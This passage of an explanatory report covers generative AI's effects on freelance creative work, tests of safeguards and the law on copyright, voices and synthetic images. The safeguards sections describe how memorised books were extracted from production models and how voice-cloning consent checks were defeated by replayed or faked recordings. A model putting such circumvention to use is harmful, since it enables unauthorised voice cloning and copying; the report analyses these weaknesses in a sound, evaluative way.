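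More recent figures come from OpenAI and Upwork. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report that between early 2023 and early 2025, job posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. Posts for video and animation grew by about a third relative to the marketplace, even though video models were improving quickly. Some clients posting these jobs were hiring people to make videos with AI. Art and illustration posts fell slightly relative to the marketplace between early 2025 and early 2026.

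The report only describes trends, with no comparison group like the one Demirci used. Both companies also benefit if people believe that AI changes freelance work rather than destroying it. In the report's data, 20 of the 63 categories don't fit the pattern of work moving from freelancers to ChatGPT.

### From fewer jobs to lower pay

A fall in job posts doesn't necessarily mean a fall in earnings. Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid slightly more, but also that more freelancers competed for each one. Writers who still get work may be better off, but the average excludes those who no longer get any.

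The economist Christos Makridis looked at pay among artists more broadly, including those with ordinary jobs. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, he reports no clear short-run fall in earnings in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models. The results for employment were ambiguous, and working hours changed more clearly than pay.

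This result seriously challenges the claim that AI has already made artists poorer in general, but it doesn't contradict the freelance studies. Clients can stop commissioning small jobs immediately, whereas employers seldom cut salaries that quickly. The result is also less reassuring for illustrators than for writers, because Makridis ranked occupations by their exposure to language models, and image generators are a greater threat to illustrators.

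None of these studies measures the income of voice actors or audiobook narrators. Demirci's "audio services" are mainly production and sound design, and the data end before the best voice-cloning tools appeared. Voice work isn't among the 15 largest gains or 15 largest losses in Chin's figures, but the category may be too small for even a steep fall to show up. The V.O.I.C.E. project collects incidents experienced by voice actors but doesn't measure how much work they have lost.

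### What people gain

AI benefits clients who no longer pay for product descriptions and small charities that could never afford an illustrator. Freelancers gain too. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%. Its author also interviewed 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who use the same tools that their clients could use instead of hiring them. Refusing to use AI would make these freelancers slower without stopping their clients from using it.

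Some musicians told TIME's reporters that AI lets more people make music. The benefit can be much greater for people with certain disabilities. Doctors used Voice Engine, for example, to restore a patient's speech. A blind person who wants a book read aloud can use a preset voice, but someone who has lost their own voice needs a clone of it. If a developer withholds only voice cloning, blind people can still listen to books, but patients may lose the chance to regain their voices unless the developer makes exceptions for them.

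### Would a delay have helped?

Google withheld Imagen in 2022, but demand for freelance image work still fell. DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion all became publicly available between July and September of that year, so withholding any one of them would probably have made little difference. Similarly, Deezer's software detects tracks from Suno, Udio and other music generators, so someone who wants to upload thousands of songs could use another if one were withheld.

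ChatGPT is a harder case. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 throughout the "before" period in Demirci's study, yet writing jobs did not start to fall behind until ChatGPT came out. The free, easy chat window seems to have mattered a great deal. Delaying ChatGPT could have given writers some time, perhaps more than a few months, because its success pushed competitors to release their own chatbots sooner. But a delay would only have postponed writers' losses unless they used the time to move into other work, and it would also have postponed the benefits for everyone else.

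Deezer can refuse to recommend AI tracks or pay for fraudulent streams, and arXiv can limit submissions, whichever model people use. Developers could make these measures easier without withholding a model. Deezer says it can add detection for practically any music generator if it has examples of the output, so a developer could supply those before launch.

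## Tests of safeguards: copying, consent checks and watermarks

If two models could do equal harm, a developer would still have reason to be more cautious with the one that is harder to make safe. Output type plausibly affects how hard that is. A program can search an essay for copied sentences more easily than it can search a song for a copied tune, and a phone call has no place for the kind of label that can go under a picture.

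### Copying in text

A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights contain it in some form. Researchers usually look for this by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the material. In the standard test for text, they take 100 tokens (words and fragments of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is the accepted minimum for a match. Any model that writes fluent English will produce shorter matches by chance.

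Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a language model appears to have memorized text that it could simply have predicted. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 similar passages dated after the data ended. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54% of the passages it had trained on. The estimated false-positive rate was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent copying could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the model matched only 0.74%, but the false-positive rate was close to zero.

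Without such a comparison, a test can produce a high number that means little. The paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that language models, after extra training, could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper objects that this figure counts any run of five matching words, and that the matches came from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries that could have given away some of the wording. The paper did find copied passages hundreds of words long, but they don't support the 85–90% claim. Cooper made these objections public after people considering copyright lawsuits asked about citing the paper.

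Averages are also a poor guide to how much of a particular book a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most models had not memorised most of the books. But one, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given the book's first few words.

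Closed products can do this too. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got 76.8% of the same novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without bypassing either model's safeguards, though most of their experiments on in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

A model may also have memorised text that hardly anyone could extract. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Authors and developers could therefore cite different but accurate figures for the same book.

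### Copying in images and music

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) counts two pictures as the same if the distance between their pixels is small enough. Exact matching would miss a slightly brighter copy, which could differ from the original in every pixel. The researchers took captions from the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. If a caption kept producing nearly the same picture, they compared that picture with the training data. They found 94 near-copies, and inspecting the most suspicious pictures by eye raised the total to 109.

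The same researchers tested Imagen, the model Google had withheld, on the 1,000 most-duplicated images in its training data and found 23 copies. That rate is about 70 times Stable Diffusion's, but the Imagen test used only the images most likely to be copied. Their test on unusual images is a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

Pixel distance can mislead in both directions. In a test on very small pictures, nearly all the "copies" that met a strict threshold were just blue skies or green landscapes. But a convincing new picture of Barack Obama did not count as a copy because it matched no particular photograph, so a model could pass a copying test and still be very good at faking people.

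How much a model copies depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small image models on different numbers of pictures and generated 500 samples from each. The model trained on 100 pictures produced 483 copies, and the one trained on 1,000 produced 2. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) notes that among large image models, exact copying is much rarer in newer ones whose developers removed duplicates from the training data.

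Google adapted the text test for MusicLM, the music model it initially withheld. The model first outlines a piece as a series of tokens, 25 for each second, and then turns them into sound (Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues, 2023, *MusicLM*). The researchers chose random examples from the training data and gave the model a compressed description of each one's sound, along with up to ten seconds of its tokens. They compared the next five seconds the model generated with the original. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly.

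Different tokens can sound alike, so the researchers also looked for approximate matches. They compared how often each token occurred in the two passages, treating similar-sounding tokens as close, and set a threshold that fewer than 0.01% of mismatched pairs would meet. About 1% of the examples met it. The closest matches tended to be repetitive passages, which may be too generic to indicate copying.

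A later check gives more reason to doubt the 1% figure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, ran a MusicLM-style test on output from their own music generator, in which listeners had confirmed 32 copies. The test found one copy and wrongly flagged 33 unrelated passages. The researchers' own detector, built to compare compositions, found 29 copies. The comparison probably overstates their detector's advantage, because they had used it to help select the passages for judging and the three listeners were co-authors. The MusicLM test may also have worked better on MusicLM. Even so, missing 31 of 32 copies is a poor result for a test that developers might use to reassure musicians.

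Few developers of music models measure copying, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026). Test results depend on the prompts testers use. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes research in which the song generator YuE reproduced existing songs when given their lyrics. Google's test of MusicLM didn't use lyrics, so it could not have found this problem.

The definition of a copy matters just as much. *ChatMusician* (2024), which describes a model that writes musical notation, reports that 0.02% of its outputs were identical to the original and that 0.24% shared at least 80% of their tokens. The looser definition gives a rate 12 times as high. (The paper describes a sample of 500, in which a single match would already be 0.2%, so the lower figure is puzzling.)

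| Model tested | Training examples tried | What the model received | What counted as a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B (text) | 5,000 Wikipedia passages | The preceding 50 tokens | The next 50 tokens, exactly | 0.74% |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | The 350,000 most duplicated | A caption, tried 500 times | A small pixel distance, or a near-copy by eye | 109 images, or 0.03% |
| MusicLM (music) | A random selection | A description of the sound and up to 10 seconds of tokens | The next 5 seconds, exactly or approximately | Under 0.2% exact, 1% approximate |

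These results can't be used to rank text, images and music. Ten seconds of a song is a much bigger hint than a caption, and nobody has established how many seconds of music are equivalent to 37 words. The research teams also chose their examples differently. If the Stable Diffusion team had tried random images instead of the most duplicated ones, it would probably have found an even lower rate with the same model.

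### Consent checks for cloned voices

Copying a voice is the whole purpose of a cloning tool, so the safeguard has to establish whether the speaker agreed. xAI's *Custom Voices* describes a typical check:

1. The speaker reads a set phrase aloud.
2. A speech-recognition program turns the recording into text and compares it with the phrase.
3. Another program converts this recording and the longer voice sample into speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers describing how a voice sounds.
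4. If the two lists are similar enough, the system accepts that the same person made both recordings and creates the voice.

The first two steps test the words and the last two test the voice. The steps don't establish who the speaker is, so a fraudster could try to pass with fakes of the victim's voice, as they could with OpenAI's check. xAI tells customers that they can't clone someone else's voice, but its announcement includes no test results to support this.

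A similarity threshold strict enough to keep out people who merely sound like the speaker will also reject some genuine speakers who have a cold or are using a different microphone. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of impostors' attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so limiting attempts may matter as much as matching voices accurately.

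Even a genuine recording doesn't show what the speaker agreed to. OpenAI lets a customer use one consent recording for several voices, and the set phrase the speaker reads out doesn't include the voice's purpose. An actor who thinks the voice will read audiobooks says the same sentence as one who has agreed to political advertisements.

Many products have had much weaker checks. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies did not take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The investigators tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew (2025).

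| Product | Check in early 2025 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box, or make a similar declaration, to claim the right to the voice | The user can lie |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Investigators played a recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Another cloning service could fake it |

NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard "somewhat effective", which seems fair. It would stop someone who had only a clip from social media, unless they also had access to a service with weaker safeguards. How well each company's safeguards work therefore depends partly on its competitors' safeguards.

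The audit found real weaknesses but did not measure how often criminals used them, and it predates OpenAI's and xAI's current checks. Follow-up has come mainly from politicians and campaigners. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee has published letters from Senator Maggie Hassan to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and another company, VEED. Biometric Update notes that Hassan's questions closely follow a Consumer Reports recommendation that services block audio containing phrases common in scams.

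In July, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) publicised a complaint alleging that Speechify had "virtually no meaningful safeguards" against fraud. It objects in particular that users can certify their own right to a voice and open accounts under false names. These are allegations rather than a new test of all six products, so they can't show whether voice cloning in general has become safer.

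### Watermarks and labels

Consent checks protect the person being imitated, while provenance marking is meant to help the audience. The simplest kind of marking is metadata, a description of the file's origin stored alongside its contents. Metadata works in much the same way for every output type, and it is easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot or copies text into an email.

A watermark hides a signal in the output itself. Text has the least room for one, because any change to a word is visible to the reader. One method divides the vocabulary into two halves, in a secret way that changes from word to word, and nudges the model towards one half. Suppose ordinary writing uses the favoured half 50% of the time and watermarked writing uses it 70% of the time:

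- In a passage of 200 words, the watermarked version would contain about 140 favoured words instead of 100. Chance variation is typically about 7 words, so the difference is obvious.
- In a passage of 20 words, it would contain about 14 instead of 10. Ordinary writing would reach 14 about 6% of the time.

A watermark like this could therefore work on an essay but fail on a short social media post. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which used no watermark, was also less reliable on short passages. Computer code is even harder to watermark because a program often has to use one particular word.

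Other formats have much more room for a watermark. A 1,024-by-1,024 picture has about a million pixels, and a watermark can change many of them by amounts too small to see.

| Output | Room for a hidden signal | Everyday changes that can weaken it | Where people could see a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Little, especially in short passages or code | Rewording, translation, quoting a sentence | Beside a post, but seldom in pasted text |
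| Images | A lot | Cropping, shrinking, heavy compression | Beside or on the picture |
| Voice and music | A lot in a clean recording | Compression, background noise, a phone line | In a music app, but not on an ordinary call |
| Video | The most, across many frames and often a soundtrack | Compression, short clips, filming a screen | Beside or on the video |

These differences come from the formats, but a well-designed watermark in one format could easily outlast a poor one in another. Watermarks are also less likely to survive deliberate attempts to remove them than ordinary editing.

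A watermark's usefulness depends on what happens after the file leaves the developer. A social network can check for a watermark and display a label, but only if it has a suitable detector and chooses to use it. OpenAI tells customers who create voices from descriptions to inform listeners that the speech is AI-generated and to preserve any watermarks. Fraudsters won't comply, though honest companies may. The lack of a watermark also doesn't prove that material is not AI-generated, because it might come from a model that never added one.

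Developers can also train programs to recognise synthetic output that has no watermark, but a program that scores well on one test may do worse on a harder one, as Meta found with its Voicebox detector. A phone company could in principle run such a detector during a call and warn the person who answers.

### Checking words, voices and tunes

A developer can filter what a voice model says with the same tools it uses for text, by running a transcript of the speech, or the script if there is one, through a text classifier. This should catch spoken instructions for making a weapon about as well as written ones, if the transcript is accurate.

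A developer can't tell from a transcript whose voice is speaking. "Mum, I've had an accident and I need money" could be a line from a radio play or the start of a fraud. Blocking common scam phrases, as Consumer Reports recommends, would stop some criminals but might also prevent a bank from recording a warning about scams. To check identity, a developer needs a separate test that compares the audio with an approved speaker's voice, as OpenAI's classifier for GPT-4o does.

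Music needs another test, because a filter that compares lyrics with a database of existing songs can miss a copied melody with new words. Kim and colleagues' detector compares compositions rather than overall sound, since a copied tune may be in a different key or played on another instrument. Developers can also intervene during generation. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes a method that steers an audio model away from memorised material.

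Images raise a similar problem to voices. Blocking celebrities' names in prompts doesn't stop a user from uploading a photograph of a classmate, who wouldn't be on any list of famous faces. So some output types need more kinds of checks than others. But text can also be hard to filter, because a request to find a flaw in a program could come from its owner or from a thief.

### What is left after a download

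Nearly all these safeguards depend on the developer running the model.

| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and output | Apply to every user, and the developer can update them | The user can leave them out |
| Consent check | Can block the creation of a voice | The user can skip it |
| Watermark | The developer can add it to everything | The user can often switch it off; one built into the weights may be harder to remove |
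| Suspending accounts | Stops a known abuser from using that account | There is no account to suspend |
| Removing material from training data | Limits what the model has learned | Still helps, until someone retrains the model |

DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, the two leading image models of 2022, illustrate the difference. OpenAI could suspend suspicious users of DALL·E 2 and keep updating its safeguards, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse*. Stability AI could do neither for people who had downloaded Stable Diffusion. The protection in the last row of the table is the most useful for open weights, but retraining is now routine. Civitai reported that in 2024 its users trained 446,000 LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach a model a new subject or style.

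*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that developers should still make misuse difficult, because obstacles reduce harm even when a determined person can get past them. This is a good reason to filter an open-weight model's training data and to leave out abilities most users don't need, as Microsoft did with the voice-copying component of VibeVoice Realtime. It is a weaker reason to rely on a consent check the user can delete.

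Hosting a model allows its developer to control it but doesn't guarantee that the developer will do so effectively. The voice-cloning services that asked users to tick a box could have checked the recordings, and Gemini and Grok reproduced most of a novel while running on their developers' servers. No study has tested the same safeguards across every output type and both forms of access, so the comparison relies more on how the controls work than on a common measurement.

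On that basis, a developer's control over a model depends more on how people access it than on what type of output it produces. A developer that hosts a voice or image model can block requests to copy a stranger's voice or undress a stranger in a picture, but can't enforce those blocks on a downloaded copy. Output type matters most for live speech, because the listener has little time to check it and nowhere to see a label. Checks made before anyone clones a voice are therefore especially important, and a developer that publishes a voice-cloning model's weights can no longer enforce them.

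## What the law attaches to each type of output

How much a developer could lose in court depends on who can sue and what they have to prove. Copyright owners are in a strong position because they can sue over what went into a model as well as what comes out. In the United States, they can often claim a set sum for each work without showing that they lost money. A father who is tricked by a cloned voice into sending his savings to a scammer has a clear claim against the scammer, if anyone can find them, but a much less certain one against the company whose software made the voice.

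### Two copyrights in one song

A recorded song usually has two copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* explains that one covers the composition (the tune and any lyrics) and the other covers the recording. Authorship of the composition generally belongs to the composer and lyricist, while authorship of the recording belongs to the performers, the producer or both. A band that makes a cover version uses the composition but not the original recording.

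US law protects recordings less than compositions. Under section 114(b) of the copyright statute, the owner of a recording can't stop someone from making a new recording from other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. A human impersonator can therefore sound exactly like a famous singer without infringing the singer's recordings. The same is probably true of an AI song that contains none of the original audio, though it could still infringe the composition by copying the tune.

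This makes training especially important to record companies that sue as owners of recordings. They may have no claim over a song that merely sounds like one of theirs, but a developer has to copy the recordings to train a model on them.

### What a case can cost

The U.S. Code (2025) allows a court to award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Copyright owners generally qualify only if they registered the work in time.

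The sums grow quickly when a case covers thousands of works. *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), from PayAuthors, a site that tracks copyright cases against AI companies, describes two suits by record companies against Suno, one over 560 recordings and the other over 60,202. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports a photography company's claim that three firms trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures. Anthropic settled a case covering about 482,000 books.

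| Case | Works | At $750 each | At $30,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suno, first suit (music) | 560 | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84 million |
| Suno, second suit (music) | 60,202 | $45 million | $1.8 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Car photographs (images) | 100,000 | $75 million | $3 billion | $15 billion |
| Anthropic (text) | 482,000 | $362 million | $14.5 billion | $72 billion |

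These figures are limits, not forecasts, and they assume the owners win on every work. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so Suno could argue that an album of ten songs counts as one work. If every recording in the second suit came from such an album and the court agreed, the highest figure would fall from $9.0 billion to about $900 million.

The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier in letting copyright owners choose statutory damages, and note that the law provides little guidance on where in the range an award should fall. The maximum is 200 times the minimum, so even a developer with a good defence has a reason to settle.

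### The largest payment so far is over text

Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay authors and publishers about $3,000 per book. That is four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum for wilful infringement. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known US copyright settlement and says the lawsuit is one of dozens of copyright cases against AI companies.

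In 2025, Judge William Alsup found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of them from pirate websites. Because the liability came from how Anthropic got the books, a developer could face the same claim even if its model never repeated a sentence from them, and filtering the model's output would be no defence.

Alsup accepted Anthropic's argument that the training was fair use, a US defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other factors. In September 2026, an appeals court rejected the defence in a different case over text. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026), it upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against a company that had copied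 protected material to build its training data. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, but lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases soon.

Text developers also face claims in Europe. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. The dispute was over song lyrics, so owners of music rights won a case about a text model. OpenAI has appealed. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has since suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, though the opinion does not bind the court.

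### Music cases in Boston and Munich

PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admits training its program on millions of recordings and taking training audio from YouTube with a downloading tool. Suno argues that this was fair use and that the record companies are misusing their copyrights.

The federal court in Massachusetts may have to decide whether Suno also broke a law against bypassing technical protections. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher", a changing code that makes its audio harder to download, and the two sides disagree about whether that law covers it. Motions that could decide the first case are due on 22 June 2027. Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first.

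The record companies also argue "market dilution", the theory that AI songs can harm the market for human songs by competing with them, even if they copy none of them. This is the copyright argument closest to the societal disruption that musicians complain about. US judges disagree about the theory. In 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria favoured it in a case over Meta's text models, though the writers who sued lost for lack of evidence. Alsup rejected a similar argument. The record companies may also lack evidence if AI music has as small a share of listening on other services as the 1–3% that Deezer reports.

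Some of the music cases have ended in licences. Warner settled with Suno, which can now train on licensed music, according to *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026). Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. They claim it found a roundabout way to train its latest models on unlicensed songs (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Sony was also still suing Udio in June 2026, according to *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (Tech Times, 2026).

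In Germany, GEMA won a ruling against Suno on 31 July 2026. Simmons &amp; Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) explains that the claim covered six compositions, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", but not the recordings. GEMA prompted Suno with each song's title, lyrics and a description of its style, without specifying the melody. It repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs most strikingly similar to the originals.

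The Munich court concluded that Suno's model had memorised the songs. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material for patterns. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* sets out how the court divided training into two phases:

1. The developer collects the songs and converts them into a form that a computer can process. The exception can cover these copies because they only prepare for the analysis.
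2. The model retains the songs in its weights. The exception does not cover these copies, because they serve no further analysis and the model can reproduce the songs from them.

The court also rejected Suno's defence on the independent ground that the exception requires lawful access and Suno had got around YouTube's cipher. It held Suno, rather than the person typing the prompts, responsible for the infringing songs.

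Choosing the best of up to 176 attempts shows that a model can reproduce a song, but not how often it does so for ordinary users. Researchers found with the song generator YuE that supplying the lyrics also makes reproduction more likely. GEMA didn't need to show how often a model copies songs to establish that copies existed, but a songwriter's actual losses depend on how often it happens. Morrison Foerster expects the prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

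The court even examined US law, under which it also rejected fair use, and ordered Suno not to use the six works for training in the United States. The judgment is not final, and the court has yet to set damages. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* presents the ruling as confirmation that AI companies must buy licences from GEMA even for training in the US. That is GEMA's interpretation, and the German ruling doesn't bind the court in Massachusetts.

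### Images and the status of model weights

English courts have so far treated the developer of an image model more leniently. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, and Mrs Justice Smith (2025) gave judgment in November 2025, when little of the original case remained. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains that Getty had dropped its claim over training because it lacked a sufficient connection to the UK. Getty also dropped its claim over the model's pictures after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, so a safeguard on output reduced the developer's legal exposure.

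The main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the UK. Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy. She ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights do not store copies of Getty's pictures.

The Munich and London rulings may be compatible, because they concern different models and models differ greatly in how much they memorise. Researchers had recovered very few copied images from Stable Diffusion, whereas GEMA obtained recognisable versions of all six songs in its case.

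The London case matters particularly for open weights. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that, according to the judge, offering weights that people then downloaded in the UK amounted to importing them. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’* that Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026. If Getty wins, a developer that trained a model abroad could be liable for publishing it in the UK.

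### Faces and voices

Copyright generally protects works rather than people, so it offers little help to someone whose voice a model imitates. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports audit of voice-cloning services. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims but let the actors continue under state law, including a civil rights statute that forbids using a person's voice for trade or advertising without written consent.

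Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, is more specific. It protects every individual's voice, whether a recording contains the real voice or a simulation, which fills the gap left by the US rule on sound-alike recordings. The Act also applies to anyone who supplies a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. A speech model with preset voices should be safe from liability under this provision. A general cloning service is harder to classify because its customers may be copying their own voices or someone else's. A working consent check would help its defence.

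Record companies can enforce the Tennessee law on behalf of artists under exclusive contracts. A singer may therefore have a well-funded company to bring the case, while a teacher whose pupils clone her voice would have to find her own lawyer.

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, long before voice cloning was easy. A company must give written notice and get a written release before it collects a fingerprint, a scan of face geometry or a voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, without proving further harm. The legislature reasoned that people can replace a stolen account number but not a part of their body.

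A voiceprint is a measurement of a voice that can identify the speaker, so a recording does not automatically count as one. The speaker embeddings that xAI uses to check consent might qualify, because they are meant to establish whether two recordings come from the same person. This safeguard against cloning could therefore create legal liability. A company that ran such a check on 100,000 Illinois residents without the required release could owe $100 million at the lower rate. Before August 2024, the total could have been much higher, because the state's Supreme Court had ruled that every scan counted as a new violation. Legislators then limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method.

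The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators and representatives reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Like the Tennessee law, it would cover products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. It would apply to sound and pictures but not writing, so it would not cover a chatbot that imitated someone's style of texting.

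### Sexual images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement took effect more than four months after Grok's account posted large numbers of sexualised pictures on X.

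The Act applies to a "visual depiction", which includes video but not a written story or a sound recording. It covers a fake only if a reasonable viewer could not tell it from a real picture, so it leaves out obvious fakes, which can also harm the person they show.

The criminal penalties apply to the person who publishes the image and the removal duty applies to the platform, so neither covers a developer that only publishes an image model's weights. Victims have also wanted a stronger right to sue, and in January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act. The bill would let them sue people who make or share such images for at least $150,000, which is also the maximum in statutory damages for wilfully infringing the copyright in one song.

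The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, so a user can break the law before publishing anything. The EU goes further by banning companies from offering "nudification" tools.

Laws on sexual images of children are the strictest, but they too depend on the format. US law bans computer-made images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court struck down part of an earlier ban because it covered images whose production had harmed no child. Prosecutors therefore often rely on a separate statute against obscene pictures of children, including drawings. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that appear to be photographs, whether or not they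 show a real child.

These laws also make it harder to test image models. A developer that asks its own model for child abuse imagery to test its safeguards could commit a crime if they fail. The UK government proposed an exemption for authorised testers in November 2025. Developers don't face a comparable problem when they ask a text model for working attack code on their own computers.

### AI voices in phone calls

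The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase includes AI-generated voices. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. A campaign of 10,000 illegal calls could cost the caller $5 million to $15 million.

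The rule treats cloned and invented voices alike, which suits a law against unwanted calls but not one against impersonation. A shop breaks it by using a preset voice to advertise to people without their permission. A fraudster who pretends to be someone's nephew, speaking live in his own voice, does not break this particular rule. Liability falls mainly on whoever makes the call, so the developer of the voice model faces less legal risk unless it is closely involved.

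The FCC's ruling also became less secure in June 2025, when the Supreme Court held in a case about unwanted faxes that trial courts don't have to follow the agency's interpretation of this law. Judges can still agree with the FCC, and the words "artificial voice" describe synthetic speech well.

### Labels and the exception for text

Legislators have distinguished between output types most openly in their labelling rules. The EU, California and China all require marks on AI-generated pictures, sound and video, but their rules on text differ.

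| | Text | Images, audio and video |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Hidden mark; public notice only for some published text | Hidden mark; public notice if the material is a deepfake |
| California AI Transparency Act | None | Hidden mark, and the option of a visible or audible one |
| China's labelling measures | Notice at the beginning, middle or end, with hidden data in files | Notice suited to the format, with hidden data in files |

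Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, though generators already on sale got a few more months to add hidden marks. The developer must make a generator's output detectable as AI-generated, unless the tool only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user supplied. A business or other organisation that uses a model to make a deepfake must tell the audience that it was made with AI. For obvious satire and fiction, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

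The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, sound or video that resembles an existing person, place, object or event and could pass for real. An original pop song in an invented voice would need a hidden mark but usually no announcement to listeners. Article 50 is about deception, so it doesn't address the risk that the song could take listeners away from musicians.

Organisations have to disclose AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. Even then, they are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense if the purpose is accountability, because readers of a newspaper article can complain to the editor even if AI wrote the first draft. It would make much less sense for a cloned voice, because an editor's approval wouldn't mean the person had really said those words.

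EU law also requires the hidden marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible, given the "specificities and limitations" of each type of content. This wording could allow a weaker mark on a paragraph than on a photograph.

California's law does not cover text. The statute gives no reason, but a plausible one is that text is hard to mark. Legislators postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026, and it applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. Those companies must also offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a picture, video or sound. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

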